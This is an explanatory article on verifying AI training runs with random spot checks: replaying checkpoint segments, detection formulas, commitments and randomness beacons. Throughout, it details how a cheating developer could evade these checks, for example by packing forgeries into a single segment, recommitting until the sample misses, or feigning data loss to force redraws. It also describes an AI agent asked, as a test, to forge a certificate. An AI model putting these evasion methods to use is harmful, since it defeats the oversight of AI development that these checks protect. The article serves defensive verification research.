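# Correlated cheating across simultaneous random spot checks of AI training runs

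## How spot checks of a training run work

In a spot check of a training run, an outsider called the verifier re-examines a random sample of the work that supposedly produced an AI model. The party that trained the model, called the prover, must show that it followed the rules, which might limit how much computing power goes into a model or forbid some kinds of training data. The prover may be a company or a state. The verifier does not trust the prover, and may be a regulator, a customer or a rival government.

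This kind of sampling is older than modern machine learning. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace it to earlier schemes for catching remote computers that skipped their assigned tasks or made up the results. Researchers now propose using it to verify treaties. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list re-running randomly sampled stretches of training among the ways states could check each other's large AI projects, but they add that many of the technologies involved still need to be built or stress-tested.

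### Updates, checkpoints and segments

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights. Training usually begins with random weights and improves them in small steps. At each step the computer takes a batch of examples, measures how badly the model does on them (the loss), computes the direction in which the loss rises fastest (the gradient), and moves the weights a little the opposite way. In the notation of Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, one update is

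W_t = W_{t−1} − η · ∇L(W_{t−1})

where W_t stands for the weights after step t, ∇L for the gradient of the average loss over the batch, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the move.

Each update depends only on the current state of the run and the next batch, so anyone who holds the state at step 5,000 and the batches that follow can compute step 6,000 without repeating the first 5,000 steps. Besides the weights, the state that Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) store in *ReplayAudit* includes the running averages kept by the optimizer (the update rule), the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random-number generator and the place reached in the data. If any one of these is missing, a repeat that starts from the right weights can still diverge from the original run.

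Developers routinely save copies of the training state, called checkpoints, during a run. The training between two consecutive checkpoints is a segment. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, for example, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) trained GPT-2, a small language model, for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which gave 18 segments. The declared settings, ordered data, random seeds and checkpoints make up the training record, which many papers call a transcript.

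The verifier replays a segment by loading its first checkpoint, running the declared updates on the declared batches, and comparing the resulting weights with the declared final weights. The tolerance is the largest difference the verifier accepts. A segment is forged if it describes training that did not take place.

### Why the verifier samples, and what it can sample

The most obvious objection to checking a run by repeating all of it is the cost. Epoch AI estimated that the cost of hardware and energy for a frontier model's final training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 each year since 2016. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 and puts the most expensive runs at hundreds of millions of dollars. Choi and colleagues point out that a government that repeated every run would need as much computing for its audits as all developers combined.

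A full repeat may also produce different final weights, because tiny differences in how chips round numbers build up over thousands of steps. Jia and colleagues repeated the 200-epoch training of an image classifier (an epoch is one pass through the data) with the same starting weights and the same batches. The straight-line distance between the two results was about 96% of the distance between two models trained independently from scratch, so it barely distinguished an honest repeat from an unrelated model. When they restarted from the recorded weights at every step, the figure fell to 0.1%. Deterministic arithmetic can prevent this drift. Xia and colleagues used it to reproduce 2,100 fine-tuning steps bit for bit across models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Runs controlled this way can be compared exactly, but a full repeat still requires redoing all the computation.

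Secrecy is another obstacle, even when only part of the run is repeated, because replay needs the prover's weights, data and code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that these could be among a government's most sensitive secrets. It describes replay inside a data center that both sides trust, which would ideally report only whether the declared work was correct.

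Replaying randomly chosen segments is the most direct spot check. A verifier can also examine checkpoints without repeating any training. Choi and colleagues found that a language model does unusually well on data it has just seen, so a checkpoint can be tested for signs of the data used in the preceding segment. Their tests on 1% of the data took about 1.3% as much compute as the original training, which is little enough to check every segment. Unlike replay, however, these tests cannot reveal extra data that the prover never declared.

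A third source of evidence is the hardware. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that a chip's firmware, its built-in control software, should interrupt the chip at random moments, copy the part of the model's weights in its memory, and store a hash of that copy, a short digital fingerprint that changes if the data change. Inspectors would later visit a random sample of chips, read their logs, and demand a training record that accounts for each hash. A large run uses many chips, and one incriminating log is enough to expose it. The verifier must still establish that the training record is genuine, which is the problem that replay addresses.

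### The original proof-of-learning scheme

Jia and colleagues designed their scheme for disputes over who owns a model and for training outsourced to workers who may be dishonest. During training, the prover saves the weights at regular intervals. For every step, it also records which examples were in the batch, a hash of those examples, and the settings used. It then encrypts this record so that only the verifier can read it, and signs and publishes it, preferably with a timestamp, so that nobody else can later claim it as their own.

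The verifier first checks the starting weights. If the prover declares a random start, the verifier runs a statistical test of whether the weights look like draws from the declared distribution. If training began from an existing model, that model needs its own proof. The verifier then measures how far the weights moved between each pair of consecutive checkpoints, ranks these moves within each epoch, and replays the largest few. For each replay, it checks the data against the hashes, loads the earlier checkpoint and repeats the updates. If any result falls outside the tolerance, the verifier can reject the whole record.

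The original procedure checks the largest moves because honest updates tend to be small, while somebody who patches together a false history may have to jump from one set of weights to another, and that jump will stand out. The tolerance must be larger than the error of an honest replay and smaller than the distance between two unrelated models. Later researchers nonetheless found forgeries that pass the original procedure and take less computation than honest training.

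### From proving ownership to proving compliance

The cheater in an ownership dispute is a thief who has the finished weights and the training data, but not the random choices that shaped the original run. The thief has to forge a plausible training history for the model. Jia and colleagues count a forgery as dishonest only if it takes less computing than the original training, since a thief who uses as much computing as the owner did gains nothing from the theft.

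A prover that hides a breach of the rules is in a much stronger position because it did train the model and knows the true record, including every random seed. It wants the verifier to accept a false record that shows permitted data or settings. It may also be willing to spend more than an honest run would cost. Shavit gives the example of a prover that pays double to keep a forbidden run undetected.

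Shavit calls the resulting task "proof of training transcript". The verifier must accept a true record with high probability, and no method that uses less than a stated amount of computing may produce a substantially different record that passes with more than a stated probability. Shavit left open how to meet these requirements. The soundness error of a check is the highest probability that any cheater in a stated class has of passing it.

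Choi and colleagues, who study the closely related problem of proving what data went into a model, distinguish two requirements for a training record, faithfulness and uniqueness. A record is faithful if the declared training really produces the declared weights. It is unique if the prover could not feasibly find another record whose training also produces those weights. Replay tests only faithfulness. For instance, a prover could declare that the finished weights were the random starting point and that no training took place, which would leave the verifier with nothing to replay. Closing such gaps requires rules about how a run must start and the order in which it takes its data.

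The two tasks may be more similar in practice. Baker and colleagues argue that if the verifier can account for the use of all the prover's chips, it can cap the computing available for a forgery at roughly what the declared run would have needed. The prover would still know the true record.

### The usual estimate

Suppose that a share s of the segments is forged and the verifier replays k segments, chosen at random. One randomly chosen segment is genuine with probability 1 − s. The prover escapes only if all k are genuine, which happens with probability (1 − s)^k, so the chance of detection is

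1 − (1 − s)^k

If a prover alters 10% of a run's blocks (s = 10%) and the verifier checks ten at random (k = 10), the chance of escape is 0.9^10, or about 35%, and the chance of detection is about 65%. (Detection is slightly more likely if the verifier never draws the same block twice.) Jin and colleagues give the same figure for a fine-tuning run in which the prover alters 100 of 1,000 blocks and the client checks ten.

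Under this formula, each additional check multiplies the chance that a forged run escapes detection by the same factor. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, use the formula to choose the sample size, and calculate that checking 29 segments gives a 95% chance of catching a run with a tenth of its segments forged. This does not depend on the total number of segments, so 29 checks are enough for a run of a thousand segments or a million.

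Random replay is better at detecting widespread cheating than small forgeries. If 1% of the segments are forged, ten checks catch the prover less than 10% of the time, and a 95% chance of detection requires 299 checks. In the runs that Nguyen and colleagues studied, a prover who needed to alter just one segment, perhaps to plant a hidden behavior in the model, had between a 1.5% and 12% chance of being caught.

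Nguyen and colleagues also tested the formula on fabricated runs, in which the prover stopped training early and submitted its last real checkpoint as the result of every later segment. With ten checks and a tenth of the run fabricated, between 31% and 49% of the runs passed, depending on the type of network, while the formula predicted at most 35%. With half of the run fabricated, none passed. The networks were small and the prover made no attempt to fool the replay, so the experiment is better evidence for the formula's estimate of how often random checks miss fabricated segments than for the security of the scheme.

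### Independence, and the three assumptions

The formula multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if the events are independent, meaning that the result of one carries no information about the others. Two fair coins tossed separately are independent, so they land heads together a quarter of the time (one half times one half). If a rigid bar joins the coins so that they always show the same face, they are correlated. Each coin still lands heads half the time, but they now land heads together half the time as well.

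Spot checks can miss cheating independently or together. Take two checks that each miss a cheater 90% of the time. If they are independent, both miss 81% of the time. If whatever makes one miss also makes the other miss, both miss 90% of the time. Ten such checks would still all miss 90% of the time, compared with 35% for ten independent checks. A single check's miss rate is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. A cause that makes many checks miss the same cheating is called a shared failure, and the usual estimate rules it out by making three assumptions.

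One condition for a spot check is that the record cannot change after the verifier randomly chooses which segments to check. Otherwise, the prover could repair those segments, and every check would miss the cheating. The standard remedy is a commitment, in which the prover hands over a hash before the draw that ties it to one version of the record. Xia and colleagues' calculation also requires that the set of steps that would fail be settled before the verifier draws its random numbers.

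The estimate also assumes that the prover cannot predict or influence which segments are drawn. A prover who knows where the verifier will look can train those segments honestly and forge the rest. The original proof-of-learning rule does not meet this condition because it selects the segments with the largest moves, which the prover can work out from its own record. Nguyen and colleagues instead specify random numbers generated only after the commitment, such as the hash of the next block on a blockchain.

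The remaining assumption is that a forged segment fails whenever it is checked. Nguyen and colleagues recorded an exception. In their worst case, 22 of 45 fabricated runs passed, 21 of them because the draw missed every forged segment. In the other run, the draw hit the segment in which training had stopped, after 35 of its 50 steps. The replayed weights differed from the declared ones by 0.58 of the distance the segment should have covered, within that run's tolerance of 0.65. The forgery was crude, and this segment passed by accident. A prover who could deliberately keep every forged segment within the tolerance would pass all k checks, however large k was.

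## Calculating the chance of detection for a fixed record

Suppose that the record is final before the draw, that the prover can neither predict nor influence the draw, and that every forged segment fails when the verifier replays it. The chance of detection then depends only on the total number of segments N, the number of forged segments b, and the number of checks k. The usual estimate of this chance is slightly lower than the exact value.

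### Counting the samples that miss

A verifier has no reason to replay the same segment twice, so it samples k segments uniformly without replacement, meaning that every set of k different segments is equally likely. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) specifies this kind of draw, based on a secret that only the verifier knows.

Mathematicians write C(n, k) for the number of different sets of k items that someone could pick from n items. Five segments, for example, contain C(5, 2) = 10 different pairs. The prover escapes only if the verifier's whole sample comes from the N − b genuine segments, which contain C(N − b, k) sets of the right size. The chance of escape is therefore

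C(N − b, k) / C(N, k)

If two of the five segments are forged and the verifier replays two, there are ten possible pairs it could replay. Three of them contain only genuine segments, so the prover escapes detection 30% of the time. The usual estimate is (3/5)², or 36%.

The difference comes from what happens after each draw. The first segment is genuine with probability (N − b)/N. If it is genuine, the verifier sets it aside, and N − b − 1 genuine segments remain among N − 1. All the forged segments are still there, so the next draw is slightly more likely to hit one. Multiplying the chances for all k draws gives

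(N − b)/N × (N − b − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − b − k + 1)/(N − k + 1)

which equals the ratio above. No factor is larger than the first, so the product cannot exceed (1 − b/N)^k, which is the usual estimate. Strictly speaking, then, the checks are not independent, but here the correlation helps the verifier: each miss makes a hit on the next draw more likely.

The usual estimate is close to the exact chance of detection unless the verifier replays a large share of the run. Xia and colleagues calculate the exact figures for ten checks on a run of 200 steps. The verifier catches the prover 22.83% of the time if five steps would fail the check and 40.85% if ten would. The usual estimate gives 22.4% and 40.1%.

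### Why the arrangement of forged segments does not matter

The formula depends on the number of forged segments but not on their positions. A prover who forges the last hundred of a thousand segments escapes detection as often as one who forges every tenth segment. Renumbering the second prover's segments so that the forged ones come last makes the two records look the same to a verifier who draws by number. This renumbering doesn't change any probabilities, because every set of k numbers is equally likely to be drawn.

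The same argument works for any two arrangements with the same number of forged segments, so the prover gains nothing by clustering them, spreading them out, or putting them where training looks unremarkable. Choosing the positions at random doesn't help either, because every such arrangement gives the same chance of escape.

This protection disappears if some segments are more likely to be drawn than others. Xia and colleagues studied a verifier that ranks steps by how unusual the prover's reported losses and weight changes are, and makes 80% of its checks among the top 15%. They altered five steps in each of several 200-step fine-tuning runs of a 7-billion-parameter model. When they quadrupled the learning rate at those steps, ten of the verifier's checks had a 64% chance of hitting at least one altered step, compared with 23% for ten uniform checks. When they skipped updates instead, the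 altered steps looked ordinary in two of the three runs, and the verifier's chance fell to 5%.

If the prover replaced the telltale reports with smooth ones, the guided verifier would need 92 checks for a 90% chance of hitting an altered step, while a uniform draw would need 74. The researchers calculated these figures from recorded runs and did not test a prover who adjusts its reports during training. Still, the calculation shows that guided checking catches a careless prover with fewer checks, but only the uniform draw gives a guarantee that holds wherever the prover cheats.

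A verifier can sometimes narrow the search without relying on the prover's reports. In the system that Jin and colleagues designed, each block covers a few layers of the network for a few training steps, and the client supplies the training data. A provider who swaps in poisoned examples must therefore alter input blocks, where data enters the network. For a fine-tuning run with 10% of its examples poisoned, they calculate that checking 20% of all blocks, chosen uniformly at random, would detect the poisoning 35.9% of the time, while checking half as many blocks, all of them input blocks, would detect it 97.8% of the time. The arrangement argument still applies within this smaller pool, but checking only input blocks would never detect an edit to the weights of a deeper layer.

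### From bulk cheating to a single segment

The table gives the chance of escape for several combinations of cheating and checking.

| Segments in the run | Forged | Checks | Exact chance of escape | Usual estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 10 | 34.7% | 34.9% |
| 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 29 | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 (1%) | 1,000 | 0.0041% | 0.0043% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 29 | 97.1% | 97.1% |
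| 100,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 99.0% | 99.0% |

When a prover cheats in bulk, each check reduces the chance of escaping detection by roughly the same factor. A prover who forges even 1% of the run has about a 1 in 24,000 chance of escaping detection after a thousand checks.

For a single forged segment, the exact formula simplifies to 1 − k/N, so the verifier catches it with probability k/N. In a run of 1,000 segments, 29 checks catch it 2.9% of the time and 58 checks catch it 5.8% of the time. A 95% chance of detection requires replaying 950 segments. The length of the run also matters here. In a run of 100,000 segments, a thousand checks almost always catch a prover who forges 1% of the segments, but they catch a single forged segment only 1% of the time.

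Between these extremes, a 95% chance of detection takes about 3N/b checks, provided that these checks cover only a small part of the run. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) likewise conclude that the number of checks needed to detect tampering in compressed language models must grow in proportion to N/b.

### How few segments a prover needs to forge

The positions of the forged segments make no difference, but the prover decides how many to forge. Jin and colleagues conclude that its best strategy against random checks is to pack the cheating into as few blocks as possible. A verifier therefore has to estimate the smallest number of blocks the prover could forge and still achieve its purpose.

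The number of blocks a provider has to falsify varies greatly with the type of cheating. Jin and colleagues calculated the chance of detection for Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 2,048 examples. A provider who skips half of the training steps to save money has to falsify half of all blocks, and checking 5% of the blocks catches it 99.3% of the time. If it skips a quarter of the steps, the chance of detection is 87.3%. A provider who wants to tamper with a tenth of the model's parameters can do so in one step, within a single block, so even checking half of all blocks gives only a 50% chance of detection.

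Smaller blocks make this packing harder. When each block covers two layers instead of four, the same edit spreads over two blocks, and checking half of all blocks catches it about 75% of the time. Smaller blocks also require more record-keeping during training. In the team's measurements, blocks of four layers and eight steps slowed this model's training by 21%, compared with 36% for blocks of two layers and four steps.

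Altering one step changes every later step, but this usually doesn't give the verifier more chances to catch the alteration. As Xia and colleagues point out, the later steps may be computed correctly from the altered weights, and a replay that starts from those weights will then pass. A hidden behavior planted in one segment can therefore survive to the end of training while only that segment fails the check.

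In some designs, more than one draw can lead the verifier to replay the same altered step. If the prover saves a checkpoint every five steps, a verifier who wants to check the fourth step after a checkpoint must also replay the three before it. With five altered steps in a run of 200, ten uniform draws would include an altered step 23% of the time, but the verifier would replay at least one 55% of the time. So b in the formula should count the units that would fail if drawn, which may be more or fewer than the steps the prover altered.

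A few forged segments can hide a large amount of training. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020), an early work to apply this calculation to training checkpoints, warns that a prover could declare an ordinary number of steps for one segment but run many more, on a large amount of poisoned data. If the verifier does not draw that segment, it cannot confirm the number of steps. This is a serious gap for a rule that limits total computing power, because random replay limits how many segments a prover can safely forge but not how much computation each one can conceal.

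### The SciCheck trials

Nguyen and colleagues compared the formula with real replays. Their main experiment used 1,620 training runs of three kinds of small network. One separated signal from background in particle-physics data, one distinguished photographs of cats and dogs, and one compressed and reconstructed images of handwritten digits. They trained each network at three sizes, between about 100,000 and 500,000 parameters, and with three random seeds. For each of these 27 combinations, they produced 15 honest runs and 45 dishonest ones. The verifier replayed ten randomly chosen segments of 50 steps from every run.

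A third of the dishonest runs trained on corrupted data, and another third flipped the signs of some numbers in each gradient. Both kinds of cheating affected every step, so every segment failed and the verifier caught all 810 runs. The remaining 405 were the fabricated runs, in which the prover stopped training early. For these, the table compares the percentage that passed with the percentage the formula predicts. Each measured percentage comes from 45 runs, and the ranges cover the three kinds of network.

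| Share of the run fabricated | Predicted to pass, at most | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The results broadly agree with the formula, but only the first row tests it well. Forty-five runs are too few to distinguish a pass rate of 0.1% from zero, or to measure a rate of 3% with any precision.

The largest discrepancy came from the cat-and-dog network, where 22 of the 45 runs that were one-tenth fabricated escaped detection. In 21 of those 22, the draw missed every fabricated segment. Nine of each run's 83 segments contained fabricated steps, so the exact formula gives a 30% chance of missing them all, but the draws missed them in 47% of the runs. If the draws were independent, a result at least this bad would occur about 1% of the time. That is unusual, but less so because an outlier could have appeared in any of the experiment's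 nine combinations of network and severity.

The remaining run escaped because the verifier's tolerance was loose enough to accept the partly genuine segment, in which training had stopped partway. A wholly fabricated segment always failed, because its error equaled the full distance the weights should have traveled, and no verifier's tolerance exceeded 84% of that distance. For the verifier that accepted the partly genuine segment, only eight of the nine segments could fail, so the chance of escape was 34% instead of 30%.

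The effect was small because only one segment could pass this way. Nguyen and colleagues tested a single, non-adaptive method of fabrication, so the experiment does not show what happens when a prover tries to make many such segments. They also chose the segments at the start of each run, which would be unsafe if the prover could see the choice. They did not require each segment to begin where the previous one ended, so a prover could have offered honest segments from one run and delivered the model from another.

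### The Training Witnesses trials

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) applies random replay to language models but draws the sample differently. Its software runs on the prover's machine and records a short fingerprint of the weights before and after every update, along with hashes of the data and the optimizer's state. After these are recorded, a random number determines whether the software replays the update. In the paper's experiments, it replayed 1% of updates.

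The verifier checks each update independently with a fixed probability p, so the total number of checks varies. If every altered update fails when replayed, a prover who alters b updates escapes detection with probability (1 − p)^b. With p at 1%, a prover who alters one update escapes 99% of the time, one who alters a hundred escapes 37% of the time, and one who alters three hundred escapes about 5% of the time. As with a uniform draw of fixed size, the positions of the altered updates don't affect the probability of escape.

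Liu and Sharma tested the theoretical detection rates by adding, removing or replacing training sequences without declaring the change. The measured rates matched the theoretical ones almost exactly, and detection was close to certain for the amounts of data that earlier research had found necessary to poison a model. Their experiments covered models from 100 million to 2 billion parameters, but they used the larger ones mainly to measure how much the system slows down training. Every detection test with a stated model size used a model with 100 million parameters.

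They also spread the undeclared changes evenly over the run, so even a modest amount of data affected many updates. Random checks work best against this kind of bulk cheating. Liu and Sharma did not test a prover who managed to pack the same changes into ten updates. The same formula gives that prover a detection chance of just under 10%.

Liu and Sharma did test one adaptive attack, directed at the fingerprint. The fingerprint is a projection of the weights, which are multiplied by a fixed matrix to produce a much smaller set of numbers. The matrix is public, so a prover could train honestly and afterwards look for changes to the finished model that leave those numbers the same. Liu and Sharma used an optimizer to search a 100-million-parameter model for changes that would alter its output on chosen malicious text while preserving both its output on ordinary text and its fingerprint. In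 one version, they allowed only changes in directions that should not affect the projection. The fingerprint check detected every altered model that they report, and the more strongly they optimized for preserving the fingerprint, the less they could change the malicious output without also changing the ordinary output.

In a separate exercise, Liu and Sharma gave an AI coding agent a copy of the software and asked it to produce a valid certificate for a model trained on undeclared data. The agent had not succeeded after eight hours. They describe this as a minimal exercise, not a full security audit.

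Neither attack tested the replay of individual updates as a capable prover would. The optimizer altered a finished model after honest training, and did not forge updates during the run that would pass when replayed. This matters because the software compares only the fingerprint, the optimizer's state and one randomly chosen weight when it replays an update. A change that the fingerprint misses must affect at least a certain number of weights, and the mathematical proof relies on the random choice landing on one of them.

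The guaranteed detection rate for such a change is therefore far below 1% per altered update. Suppose the change had to affect at least 1,000 of 100 million weights. The software would replay the update one time in a hundred, and the chosen weight would be among those affected one time in 100,000, so the combined chance of detection would be one in ten million. The failed attacks suggest that the system detects such changes more often than this in practice, but they do not show that it would catch 1% of altered updates from a prover who designs each one to pass.

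Liu and Sharma did not test attempts to influence the draw either. Their proof assumes that each decision to replay is random and independent of the others, and that the verifier accepts only one attempt per registered run. Without the limit of one attempt, a prover could keep restarting a run until the software replayed none of the forged updates.

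## Fixing the record before the sample is drawn

The detection formulas hold only if the prover cannot change the record after the draw and cannot predict or influence which segments the verifier picks. Random sampling does not guarantee either condition. The protection comes from the order in which the two sides act:

1. The prover commits to the whole record, including the declared settings and data.
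2. The verifier, or a witness it trusts, confirms when the commitment arrived and accepts no further changes.
3. A random value that the prover could neither know nor influence becomes public, and a rule agreed in advance turns it into a list of segments.
4. The prover opens those segments, which means handing over the data behind their hashes.
5. Any answer that is missing, late or inconsistent with the commitment counts as a failure.

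Xia and colleagues specify this order for fine-tuning language models. The provider hashes every step as it trains, then seals the record. The auditor acknowledges the seal and takes the first value that a public randomness service emits afterwards. Both sides register the sampling rule and the number of checks before training starts, so neither can change them later. The researchers' prototype drew its random numbers locally after the seal, so it did not test the timing of the public service.

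### How one value fixes a whole record

A commitment works because nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same cryptographic hash. A single hash of the whole record would fix its contents, but the verifier would need the whole record to check one segment. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, avoids this. The prover hashes the items in pairs, hashes the resulting values in pairs, and continues until one value, the root, remains.

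In *Uncheatable Grid Computing and Its Application in Drug Discovery*, Murugesan and Du give an example with eight results, of which the first four are 3, 8, 18 and 7. The worker hashes 3 and 8 together to get C, hashes 18 and 7 to get D, and hashes C and D to get A. The worker combines the other four results in the same way to get B, then hashes A and B to get the root R. To prove that the second result was 8, the worker sends 8, its neighbor 3, and the values D and B. The supervisor recomputes C, A and R, and checks R against the root it already holds. To substitute another result, the worker would have to find different inputs that produce the same root.

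Doubling the number of items adds one hash to such a proof, so a proof needs about 20 hashes for a million items and about 30 for a billion. Murugesan and Du applied the method to a search for drug molecules that involved ten billion scores. Checking 1,000 of them took 0.53 MB of communication, compared with 20 GB if the worker had sent every score.

Du and colleagues introduced this combination of commitment and sampling in 2004 for grid computing, where a supervisor splits a large task among many outside computers. *Algorithmic Mechanisms for Reliable Internet-based Computing under Collusion* (2013) contrasts this method with giving the same task to several workers and comparing their answers.

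A training record needs the same structure on a larger scale. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes hashing six tensors (arrays of numbers) in every layer of the network at every training step, which is about 76 million tensors for a model with 126 layers trained for 100,000 steps. Each tensor has its own tree, and each step adds a link to a chain by hashing the previous link together with the step's root. Changing one number in one tensor changes every link from that step on, so the last link fixes all 76 million tensors and their order.

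A hash can still leak small or predictable items, because an outsider can hash a guess and see whether it matches. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) prevent this in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* by adding a secret random number, called a salt, to each item before hashing it.

The same order also works for the finished model. In *Training Witnesses*, the prover commits to every weight of the final checkpoint before the verifier samples q of them. If G of the M weights differ from the trained ones, all q samples miss the difference with probability at most (1 − G/M)^q, apart from a negligible chance of breaking the cryptography. If 1,000 of 100 million weights are changed, 300,000 samples reduce this bound to 5%. Checking that many weights is practical because comparing a weight requires no replay.

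A commitment shows only that the data have not changed since the prover made it. The prover can commit to invalid data, and the verifier will notice only if the sample includes it. Karamuk and colleagues point out that sampling the committed items also does not show that the list is complete. A prover could keep a second training run out of the record, and no amount of sampling from the declared run would reveal it.

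### Keeping the draw unknown until the record is final

A prover who knows the whole draw can pass every check, but even a partial leak helps. Suppose the verifier will check 10 of 100 segments. If the prover learns five of the ten and forges ten of the other 95 segments, it escapes detection 57% of the time, compared with 33% with no leak, because only the five unknown checks can catch it.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues keep the draw hidden with a second commitment, made by the verifier. Before training, the verifier picks a secret random number, the seed, and publishes a commitment to it. It reveals the seed only after the prover's record is final. The commitment hides the seed from the prover during training and stops the verifier from switching seeds afterwards, perhaps to inspect the segments whose contents it most wants to see.

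This arrangement has a practical weakness when training takes months. The seed exists the whole time, and cryptography does not prevent a prover from stealing it from the verifier's computers and planning the forgery around it.

A public randomness beacon removes the need for a secret, because its value does not exist until after the commitment. Karamuk and colleagues use drand, a network of independently run computers that jointly publish a new random value every three seconds. Nobody can predict a value unless a threshold number of operators collude. Nguyen and colleagues suggest using a blockchain hash, which is a weaker source if the prover can pay block producers to discard blocks with unfavorable hashes.

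When a beacon chooses the sample, the verifier has to be sure that the prover committed to its record before the random value was released. A prover who could backdate its commitment would wait for the value and then build a record to suit it. Karamuk and colleagues have the prover send the commitment to several independent servers, each of which signs a receipt with the time of arrival. The commitment specifies which future beacon value will choose the sample, and a server refuses any commitment that arrives less than a second before that value is due. Backdating fails as long as at least one of the required servers is honest.

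Naming the beacon value in advance also prevents servers from choosing different samples for the same record. If each server took the next value after the commitment arrived, network delays could cause this mismatch. Karamuk and colleagues observed such mismatches in their tests, but found none among 807 accepted submissions when the value was named in advance.

### Draws that appear while training continues

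Keeping every checkpoint until the end of a run takes a lot of storage. Nguyen and colleagues therefore have the prover commit to one epoch at a time. After each commitment, the verifier announces which of that epoch's segments it will check, and the prover deletes the checkpoints for the others. In their small networks, this reduced checkpoint storage by a factor of 5 to 17.

They also identify a flaw in the design. The number of draws is fixed, so after the last one, the prover knows that the verifier will check nothing else and can forge the rest of the run without risk.

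Suppose a run has 100 segments, ten of which are drawn for checking, and the verifier announces after each segment whether it will check it. The ten drawn segments divide the other 90 into 11 stretches, including those before the first draw and after the last. Every set of ten segments is equally likely, so all 11 stretches have the same average length, (100 − 10)/11, or about eight segments. In roughly one run in ten, the final stretch, where the prover can cheat safely, is at least 20 segments long. Announcing the draws once per epoch shortens this stretch somewhat, because the prover has already committed to the rest of the epoch in which the last draw falls.

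The prover can also benefit before the last draw. If nine of the ten draws have appeared by the middle of the run, only one remains for the other 50 segments. Forging the next segment then carries a 2% risk of being checked instead of the intended 10%.

Nguyen and colleagues have proposed but not built a repair in which the verifier checks each segment independently with a fixed probability, here 10%. The prover then can't predict later checks from earlier ones. The number of checks varies around an average of ten, and the verifier is slightly less likely to catch cheating. A prover who forges ten segments escapes 34.9% of the time, compared with 33.0% when the verifier makes exactly ten hidden draws.

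The loss is larger when the verifier checks very few items and the prover cheats on many. Karamuk and colleagues give the example of 100 items, 50 of them bad. Drawing exactly one item finds a bad one 50% of the time, while checking each item independently with a probability of 1% finds one only 39.5% of the time. Independent checking does worse because it selects no items in about 37% of cases.

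### Recommitting until the sample is harmless

A verifier may want to avoid the separate steps of committing and then waiting for a random value. Murugesan and Du mention a non-interactive version of their scheme as an improvement. The obvious way to build one is to hash the root and use the result to choose the sample. The record is then final before anybody knows the sample, which seems to satisfy the requirement.

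The prover can compute the sample before sending anything. If the sample includes a forged segment, the prover changes an irrelevant detail, such as one salt, which gives a new root and a new sample. It repeats this in private until the sample contains only genuine segments, then submits that version.

The average number of attempts is one divided by the chance of escaping a single draw. With 10% of segments forged and ten checks, that is 1/0.9^10, or about three attempts. A hundred checks would normally catch the same prover 99.997% of the time, but the prover can escape them in about 37,600 attempts on average. Changing one salt in a tree of a million items means recomputing about 20 hashes, so the whole search takes fewer than a million hashes, which an ordinary laptop can compute in seconds.

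A large enough sample would make the search infeasible. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that 842 checks reduce the chance of missing a 10% corruption to 2^−128, and that 8,840 checks do the same for a 1% corruption. Samples of these sizes don't help against a single forged segment in a long run, because nearly all of them would miss it anyway.

Including randomness that arrives later takes fewer resources. *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking outsourced training, hashes the prover's commitments together with a block hash or beacon value that becomes available only after the prover posts them, so the prover can no longer test a commitment in private.

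In a case Karamuk and colleagues consider, however, the prover registers g versions of the same data before the random value appears and afterwards shows the verifier only the one with the most convenient sample. If a single version would be caught with probability P, the prover escapes with probability 1 − P^g. With ten bad items among 1,000 and a sample of 100, a prover who registers one version escapes 35% of the time, and a prover who registers five escapes 88% of the time.

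A prover with only one registered version can still look at the draw, abandon the attempt and blame a faulty server. That excuse would be plausible, because in one configuration that Karamuk and colleagues tested, only 39 of 70 honest registrations succeeded at all three servers.

Their remedy is to agree on a name for each audit beforehand and have the servers accept only one commitment per name. After the draw, the verifier asks the servers what they hold instead of relying on the prover to forward the receipts. If a valid commitment exists under that name, the prover must complete that audit or fail it. The rule is useless if the prover can invent new names or identities, so an inspector of training runs would have to fix in advance which run each name refers to.

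Open retries need a limit as well. In Nguyen and colleagues' system, a scientist whose run fails may post another candidate, and the ledger keeps every attempt with its verdict. That suits research, where the aim is to find a procedure that works. But a regulator that ignored the earlier failures would let a cheater keep retrying until a random draw missed the cheating.

### Treating a missing answer as a failure

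Suppose the verifier draws a new sample whenever the prover says it cannot answer. A cheating prover will answer if the sample contains no forged segments and report a disk failure if it does. With 10% of the segments forged and ten checks, allowing one redraw raises the chance of escape from 35% to 58%. With unlimited redraws, the prover eventually escapes.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues treat missing data, late proofs and withdrawal after the draw as grounds for rejection, and do not let the verifier redraw or shrink the sample. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft on checks between rival states, applies the same rule to data that are missing or do not match their hash. If the penalty for not responding is lighter than the penalty for failing a check, a cheater will choose not to respond.

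This rule penalizes honest provers with unreliable storage. If each segment has a 0.1% chance of being unreadable, a thousand checks will fail 63% of honest runs. Keeping two independent copies with the same failure rate reduces the share of honest runs that fail to about 0.1%, so the strict rule is reasonable as long as the prover knows about it before training starts and can pay for backups.

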